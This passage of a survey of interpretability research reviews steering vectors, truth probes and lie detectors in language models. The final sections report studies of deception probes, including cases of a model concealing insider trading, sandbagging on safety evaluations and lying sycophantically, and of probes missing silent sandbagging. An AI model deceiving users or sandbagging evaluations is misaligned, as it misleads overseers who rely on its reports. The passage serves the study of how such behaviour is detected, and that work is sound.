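Steering can also produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Llama's activations for the days form a loop, and moving an activation around this loop made the predicted day change in order. Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line between two days, which made the prediction jump between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

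*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with linear steering of a model's estimate of a distribution's mean. Neither result concerns sentiment, and steering sentiment may not require a curved path. Tigges and colleagues steered GPT-2 with their direction and found that its reviews became steadily more negative but stayed coherent. They worried that steering could produce unnatural activations, so they relied more on their swaps, which use values from real text.

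Automatic scores can hide damage from steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, one steering setting scored 0.276 even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

### Inputs on which steering fails or reverses

Most early studies of steering reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattering the user, and steered two chat models with mean differences. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as they increased the steering strength.

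In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. An average can easily hide this. For example, if steering raises the preference by 3 on 60 questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 40, the average preference still rises by 1.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomized whether the target answer was A or B, so the vector should not have pushed the model towards either letter. But steering was much more effective on some datasets when the target was A, and on others when it was B. They suggest that in many cases the vector doesn't correspond to the intended concept. Vectors usually worked with altered prompts too, but less well on average, and they carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a practical problem because people often want to steer a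 model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for predictors of steering failure, using 36 similar datasets and one Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were better separated along the steering vector.

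The second finding is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's because the two studies made different comparisons. Braun compared mean differences for different behaviours, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same concept. If a behaviour's classes overlap along the mean difference, steering with that direction may work poorly, and steering with the best probe may work even worse.

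Braun suggests that steering fails when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That would explain both signs, but so would a dataset that mixes several behaviours under one label.

### Tests that would support the stronger claim

To get from "pushing here changes the output" to "the model represents sentiment here", researchers would need to rule out these alternatives. Useful tests include:

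- Check that the position along the direction follows sentiment in texts that separate it from topic, tone and emotional words, such as sarcastic praise or a favourable review of a sad film. The negation test is a small example.
- Swap in values from real texts instead of adding an arbitrary amount, and check that the resulting activations look normal.
- Remove the direction during ordinary use and compare the damage with the effect of removing directions for tone or topic. Random directions are too easy to beat.
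- Compare rival directions at the same side effect, and report fluency and the share of inputs on which steering reverses.
- Measure outputs that depend on sentiment but don't consist of positive or negative words, such as a star rating or a prediction of whether the customer will return. A direction that merely promotes words like "great" should fail this test.

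## Probes that separate true statements from false ones

The words of a statement such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" don't show whether it is true, whereas the words of a review usually show its sentiment. A model that represented truth would have to compare the statement with what it learned in training. Researchers hope to find such a representation because language models often write falsehoods fluently, and a probe that detects truth from activations could flag them. But true statements also tend to be more likely as text, and more widely believed, than false ones, so a probe may be tracking one of those properties instead.

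### Labelled statements on six topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that tracking truth should help a model predict text. For example, a writer is more likely to correct a misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after "The Earth orbits the sun". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed that a one-layer transformer can learn a linear separation between true and false statements when its training data groups true statements with other true ones and false statements with other false ones.

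Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, about half of them true. They ran the statements through two language models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, and recorded the activations of a hidden layer. They then trained a small nonlinear classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one topic.

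At the best layer, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on BERT's vectors. OPT itself also reached only 54% when Azaria and Mitchell gave it a few labelled examples and asked it to judge whether the statements were true.

The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT had written. Accuracy was 56–64%, depending on the layer, and the classifier called about 70% of the statements true when 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell noted that it might be treating any plausible sentence as true. With a stricter threshold, accuracy rose to 65–71%.

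They concluded that language models internally represent whether a statement is accurate. But they did not intervene on either model, so their evidence supports only the claim that a probe trained on some topics can often decode whether statements on another topic are true.

### A search without labels

People can label only statements whose truth they already know, which limits this kind of probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a fact about logic, which is that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

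1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No".
2. Record the model's activations on both. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation, so that a probe can't simply detect which word is there.
3. Train a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimize the average over all questions of

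loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalizes outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

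Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. A probe trained only on questions about whether Amazon reviews were positive also worked on other datasets, averaging 71.8%. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task.

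Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, then fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have still had the right answers internally. But they noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the false statements in it.

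### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods for a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's method across three layers. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the ordinary versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements about the other topic.

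| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Most of the original probes did worse on negated statements than guessing, which would give about 50% accuracy. They must have learned something that usually goes with truth in ordinary sentences but not in negated ones.

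On pairs of ordinary and negated statements, contrast-consistent search was 50–57% accurate, even though its loss was close to zero. In one layer, the probe's output averaged 0.99 for ordinary statements and 0.01 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting each group's average activation is meant to prevent this, but it removes only the difference between the averages. The probe tested here had a hidden layer, so it could use other differences.

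Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more consistency checks would not fix the method. For example, a probe for what most people believe would output 1 for "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" and 0 for its negation. Its loss would be zero even though the statement is false. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found settings in which such methods detect another prominent feature instead of knowledge.

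### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler statements, more varied tests and interventions. They studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They first used activation patching to find where to probe. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true, then copied in activations from a run on the same sentence about Toronto. Activations over the statement's last word and full stop strongly affected the answer, so they trained their probes there.

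In the two larger models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes also generalized better when the training data included statements along with their opposites.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether likelihood could explain their truth probes' results. In ordinary statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70B model gave to the text. In negated ones, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and likelihood conflict, so likelihood can't account for everything the truth probes detect.

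They then tested whether the models use these directions. They asked a model to label Spanish translations "TRUE" or "FALSE" and added the direction at the end of each false statement, or subtracted it at the end of each true one. An effect of 0 means that the model's answers did not change. An effect of 1 means that it labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for mean-difference directions:

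| Statements used to compute the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

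A direction computed from statements about cities can therefore reverse a model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. This is much better evidence that the model uses the direction than any probe score would be. As with sentiment, the size of the effect depended on the method used to find the direction. In the 13B model, the cities direction from an ordinary trained probe had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19.

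The last row casts doubt on calling these "truth" directions. A direction for likely text, which classifies truth poorly, was more effective than three of the four truth directions at making the 70B model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark describe it as weaker than the truth directions, but it is weaker only in some comparisons. The directions also differ in length, so the comparison isn't exact.

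Marks and Tegmark's probes separate truth from likelihood, but their interventions do not, because the test statements were ordinary Spanish translations. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in those statements, so a push towards "true" should look much like a push towards "likely". In negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the intervention on them would show whether the models use truth or likelihood.

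### One direction for truth and one for matching

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negated statements. They found that true and false statements differ along two directions, not one. In symbols, a statement's activation, measured from the overall average, is roughly

h = t·g + t·p·q

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they are negated. The direction q also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated.

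The product t·p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Rome is in France" and "Rome is not in France". So q indicates whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

This causes errors in a probe. For example, if g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2), a mean-difference probe trained on ordinary statements points along g + q = (1, 2).

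| Statement | True? | Activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Rome is in France | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Rome is not in France | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe classifies every ordinary statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. More generally, the difference between its scores on true and false negated statements is proportional to ‖g‖² − ‖q‖². The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if g is longer than q, reverses the answers if q is longer, and can't separate true from false if they are equally long. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements cancels q and leaves g, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that training on statements and their opposites helps.

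*Truth is Universal* reports the same two-dimensional structure in several models, including Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. A classifier built on this structure was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

However, the relative importance of the two directions changes across a model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary statements about cities. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

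The balance between g and q changed accordingly. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, g dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore consider the two-dimensional structure a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

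They also write that early probes mainly capture "sentence polarity", or whether the sentence contains a negation. That can't be quite right, because every statement in the negated test set contains "not", so a probe for polarity alone would score 0.5 on it. A score near 0 requires a probe that tracks whether the city and country match. The model seems to compute first whether they match, and only later combine the result with "not" to get the truth of the whole sentence.

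Poulis and colleagues also found that when judging a statement takes calculation or counting, probes first detect its truth in later layers and generalize less well. Instructing the model to assess correctness also changed the truth directions.

Probes can also perform worse when the negation is in the question instead of the statement. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, trained probes on activations from models that had been asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. It recovered to 0.802 after they removed from the probe about eight directions along which activations change when only the instruction changes.

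Pushing activations along the original probe direction raised the models' preference for the response that meant "correct" by 1.30 logits per unit when A meant "correct" and by 0.46 when B did. The direction seems to carry some information about the verdict, because if it only promoted the letter A, the push would have lowered the preference when B meant "correct". The larger effect when A meant "correct" suggests that the direction also promotes A somewhat.

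### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Most of these studies used plain facts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked how far a truth direction extends beyond them. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
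- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the model says whether an action is wrong.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user claiming expertise suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Saying something false then meant doing what the user asked, so they counted the true statements as lies.

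Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A single probe trained on all the data did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of data fail to find it. They report that Liu, Chen and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, where accuracy on new datasets fell by about 25% after training on one dataset but held up after training on more than 40.

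The labels in the expectation-inverted data are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked honesty in context would score close to 1. A score of about 0.55 fits neither. The joint probe must rank a true statement as honest in the ordinary data and as a lie in the inverted data, so it isn't tracking the truth of the statement.

A joint probe can also succeed when the model has no general variable for truth. For example, one unit might be 1 for true statements about geography, −1 for false ones and 0 for fiction, while a second unit does the same for fiction and is 0 for geography. The sum of the two units would separate true from false perfectly on both topics, even if no later layer adds them. Ying and colleagues suggest that their own general directions may be combinations of narrower ones.

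They were able to predict how well a probe would transfer from a measure of similarity between probe directions:

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where w_A and w_B are two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But this formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores match those of a good probe will naturally do well, so the close fit says little about why some kinds of truth share a direction.

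Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Chat training therefore seems to make the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, though the probes were not reliable even in the base models.

### Erasing and steering along truth directions

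Ying and colleagues used iterative projection in stages to look for directions of different breadth. They first removed five general directions found with all the data, then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally looked for directions in each domain alone. The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a dataset about insider trading. The directions found in single domains were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

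In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth, then trained new probes. The new probes were still perfect on their own kind of data, but each transferred to some other kinds and failed on others. The researchers conclude that truth directions range from general through partly shared to specific.

Combined directions are a problem at the general end of this spectrum, and confounds are a problem at the specific end, because a quirk of one dataset would produce a direction that separates true from false only in that dataset. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced such quirks.

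Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along each direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the log-probability difference between the correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Unexpectedly, domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The odds of the correct answer over the wrong one therefore rose by about 5% with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. On questions where the model was already most confident in the correct answer, the effects were about +0.10 and −0.11, respectively.

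The general direction can therefore be read from the activations, but there is no sign here that the model uses it to answer truthfully. Ying and colleagues suggest that such directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. They also say that the model causally uses the specific directions, but the effects are too small for much confidence in that. The effects were mostly changes in how strongly the model favoured an answer, not in which answer it favoured.

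The general direction may still play a role despite this result. The questions tested recall of facts, while the direction had also been fitted to sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Recalling a name is also a different task from judging a statement. When Marks and Tegmark asked a model to judge statements, a direction from one topic strongly affected its verdicts on another. Testing Ying and colleagues' general direction in the same way, on statements from every domain, would better show whether the model uses it.

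### Truth against its rivals

Likelihood could explain the probes' results in some layers but not in others. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, probes give the answer that likelihood or a simple match between city and country would predict. In the middle layers, they correctly classify negated statements, for which truth and likelihood usually conflict. This supports the claim that the model represents something beyond likelihood, at least for simple facts. The representation may still be fragile. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of true and false statements and argues that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

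Common belief is much harder to rule out as an explanation. Researchers choose uncontroversial statements so that they can label them correctly, so most people accept nearly every true statement in these datasets. Marks and Tegmark say that they can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Testing negated statements doesn't help, because people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it is not.

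The wide transfer in Ying and colleagues' data may even support the common-belief explanation. "Peter Pan can fly" is not literally true, and the ethical labels record which actions people generally consider wrong. Most people would accept these statements, like "Water boils at 100°C", as correct in context. A variable for general acceptance would explain the transfer at least as well as one for factual truth.

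The best-supported claim is that larger models encode, in their middle layers, a variable that agrees with truth on simple, uncontroversial statements, including negated ones. There is also good evidence that activations at the end of a statement affect the model's answer when it is asked whether the statement is true, though the interventions don't show whether the model is using truth or likelihood. The evidence doesn't establish a single variable for truth across facts, fiction, ethics and honesty. To separate truth from common belief, researchers could test statements that most people wrongly believe but that a model reliably marks as false.

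## From encoding truth to knowing or lying

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell showed that a classifier can often tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Moving from this result to the paper's title requires five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| People have correctly labelled statements as true or false | Reliable sources, and subjects that the model could have learned about |
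| The model's internal state separates true from false | A probe that works on new statements, including ones where truth conflicts with its usual correlates |
| That state amounts to knowledge or belief | A state that the model relies on and that also reflects its mistakes |
| The model asserts something it knows to be false | A statement that the model itself produces while the knowledge is still in place |
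| The model intends to mislead | Signs that it chose the statement for its effect on the listener |

Azaria and Mitchell have evidence for the first claim but only some for the second, because classifiers like theirs failed on negated statements. In most of their tests, the models read statements from other sources, so the models weren't asserting anything.

The paper gives three explanations for why models write falsehoods, and none involves an intent to mislead. A model writes one token at a time and can't go back, so after "Pluto is the smallest" it has no easy way to finish the sentence truthfully. A single wrong ending can also be more likely than any one of several right endings. And models often choose words at random according to their probabilities, so a false one sometimes comes up. The wording in the body of the paper is more careful than the title, and "know" and "believes" often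 appear in quotation marks.

Researchers usually define lying as stating something one believes to be false, which doesn't require an intent to mislead. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that the next train leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight. If the chatbot never learned the right time, it has stated a falsehood. If it knows the right time and says nine anyway, it has lied. If it says nine so that the traveller will miss the train, it is also trying to deceive. It could deceive without lying by truthfully mentioning a nine o'clock train and leaving out the earlier one.

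People label a statement "false" based on what they know, but the model may have learned nothing about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adds a third class of statements, about invented entities that a model is very unlikely to have learned about. A probe with only two answers has to classify these as true or false. A monitor that treated every "false" as a lie would then flag the model as lying about things it had never learned about.

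### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before researchers call it a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means the state should usually match the truth on subjects where we expect the model to be right, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Truth probes often do well on this condition, but researchers can check it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with properties such as "true and believed by most Westerners". A good belief detector should also reproduce the model's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and leave detecting false ones for later.

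**Coherence** requires the state to be logically consistent and unaffected by rephrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should work on combinations of statements. Early truth probes failed this test on statements containing "not", although later ones often passed it for simple facts.

A failed test may reflect a flaw in the probe. When Jang and colleagues changed the question from whether a response was safe to whether it was unsafe, their probe's AUROC was only 0.480, but removing the directions that reflect the instruction raised it to 0.891. Negating the question or swapping the meanings of "Yes" and "No" lowered the average AUROC of the model's own answers by 0.127, but lowered that of the corrected probe by only 0.024. So a model's answer can differ from its internal judgment because the model had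 trouble following the instructions, rather than because it was lying.

**Uniformity** means that the same method should read the state on every subject. The evidence for it is poor, since Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truths hardly worked on two kinds of lying. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject could still have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation of truth that researchers could read.

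**Use** means that the state should guide the model's output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend the newspaper instead. Marks and Tegmark ran a much narrower test, in which their interventions changed a model's answer about whether a statement was true. A general test is hard to design because behaviour also depends on goals. A model with a goal of informing people and a model with a goal of fooling them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

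Truth probes therefore do well on accuracy, fairly well on coherence for simple facts, and badly on uniformity, and researchers have barely tested whether models use what the probes detect. This is not enough evidence to call what they detect a belief.

### Finding whatever stands out most

Burns and colleagues' label-free method, contrast-consistent search, relies on coherence alone. The outputs of its probe p for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question, x⁺ and x⁻, should add up to 1 and stay away from 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy this. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set

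p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The outputs always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero whatever property h represents. For example, h could be whether the question contains an even number of letters.

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On the language model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

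In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included an opinion from a character called Alice, and this opinion was again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text, but the prompt said that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while still classifying other texts fairly well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

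Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the right answer was still in the activations. The unsupervised methods missed it because something else was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also warn against concluding that their probes had found Alice's beliefs. In the experiment where Alice states an opinion, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

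They expect more sophisticated consistency checks to have the same problem. A model trained on text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own.

### Whether a model believes the part it plays

Alice is a character in the prompt, but a model can also speak as a character. When a model playing Aristotle says that the Sun goes round the Earth, it is lying only if it still believes the opposite. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, including Darwin. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 that the person would have rejected, on the same topics.

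They trained truth probes on 1,600 ordinary statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a third test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B after three kinds of training.

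| Training | Rise in probe score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on a character's voice and worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that makes a model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The claims in the last row differ from those in the other rows, and its probe score covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people who committed them. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, because prompts and short training change a model's output far more than its probe scores.

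Two of their other results complicate this. After the short training, the falsehoods that a persona would have believed scored 0.43. Training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. The probe may therefore partly track how plausible a claim is, or how often people have believed it. For all 15 personas, the persona prompt also lowered scores less for falsehoods the person would have believed than for falsehoods the person would have rejected. So taking on a persona did change the state that the probe reads, but not enough to make the falsehoods look true.

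The middle row of the table shows why "belief" needs a definition here. Judging by the probe, the model still mostly treats the character's claims as false, yet it defends them and reasons from them most of the time. If a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, the model has largely adopted the claims, but if a belief requires a particular internal state, the model is still playing a role.

### Eight probes and three confounds

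von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid this dispute by measuring lies against the beliefs of the default assistant. If a model says that the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther, and would normally say that it is round, they count the answer as a lie. Their reason is practical, since users see the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason for writing it.

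They collected 8,916 answers from three models, using 15 personas such as an astrologer, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each model answered each question once as a persona and once as a helpful assistant, and the first author checked the final set by hand. A probe could succeed on this basic version just by detecting the persona prompt, so the researchers made a second version that placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt.

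They also wrote three tests in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt includes a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, along with examples of them, so that the false answer becomes the more likely one.
- *Persona belief.* The prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but doesn't tell the model to express it.
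- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table shows how well eight earlier probes and a new one ranked true answers above false ones on Llama-3.3-70B, measured by AUROC.

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Basic version | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
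|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
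| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on at least one of the three confound tests. Seven scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, and most of these almost always ranked the wrong answer in the correct brackets above the correct answer in the wrong brackets.

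Von Klinski and colleagues attribute such failures to confounds in the training data. That can't fully explain the failure of the probe in the first row, because its training statements included no instructions to follow or violate. The model itself may have a broad variable for whether a response is right in context, covering both false answers and answers in the wrong format. A truth probe would pick up that variable whenever its training data contained only one kind of mistake.

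The "Did you lie?" probe may also have failed because the model judges honesty from the persona's point of view. A sincere flat-earther who says that the Earth is flat isn't lying. On this explanation, the probe would rank the answers in reverse when both follow the persona prompt, which is consistent with its score of 0.33. It may be detecting a kind of honesty that differs from the researchers' definition.

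The new probe's training data included questions where the instructions required the wrong answer, which separated truth from likelihood and compliance. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising, as the researchers say. Its score of 0.98 when both answers followed the same persona prompt is more impressive, because its training included no personas. Other confounds probably remain, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three confound tests but scored only 0.17 on that persona test.

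### Deception probes and telltale text

Three of these eight probes come from the best-known work on detecting deception, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B, tested them on situations unlike the training data, and found that ordinary logistic regression worked best. In one situation, a model acting as a trading agent conceals insider trading. In another, a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a safety evaluation.

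They reported that their probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold for flagging a response. With the correction, the probes caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

The training data for one of the probes also makes it hard to say what that probe detects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed the same true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, so the honest and "deceptive" examples differed only in the instruction. A probe could learn to detect the instruction to be dishonest and still do well whenever deception follows such an instruction. This would explain why its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 in the persona experiment once honest and deceptive answers followed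 the same prompt.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied this weakness for sandbagging, flattery of the user and bias. A probe can get a high score from a system prompt that tells the model to underperform, or from written reasoning in which the model says it will. When the researchers filtered out such text, the probes did significantly worse. They also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

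The scores of 0.89 and 0.51 come from different models as well as different text, so missing words may not explain the whole drop. A model trained to fail may do so by habit, without any state like that of a model deliberately underperforming because it was instructed to. Either way, a score of 0.51 is too low to be useful for catching silent sandbagging.

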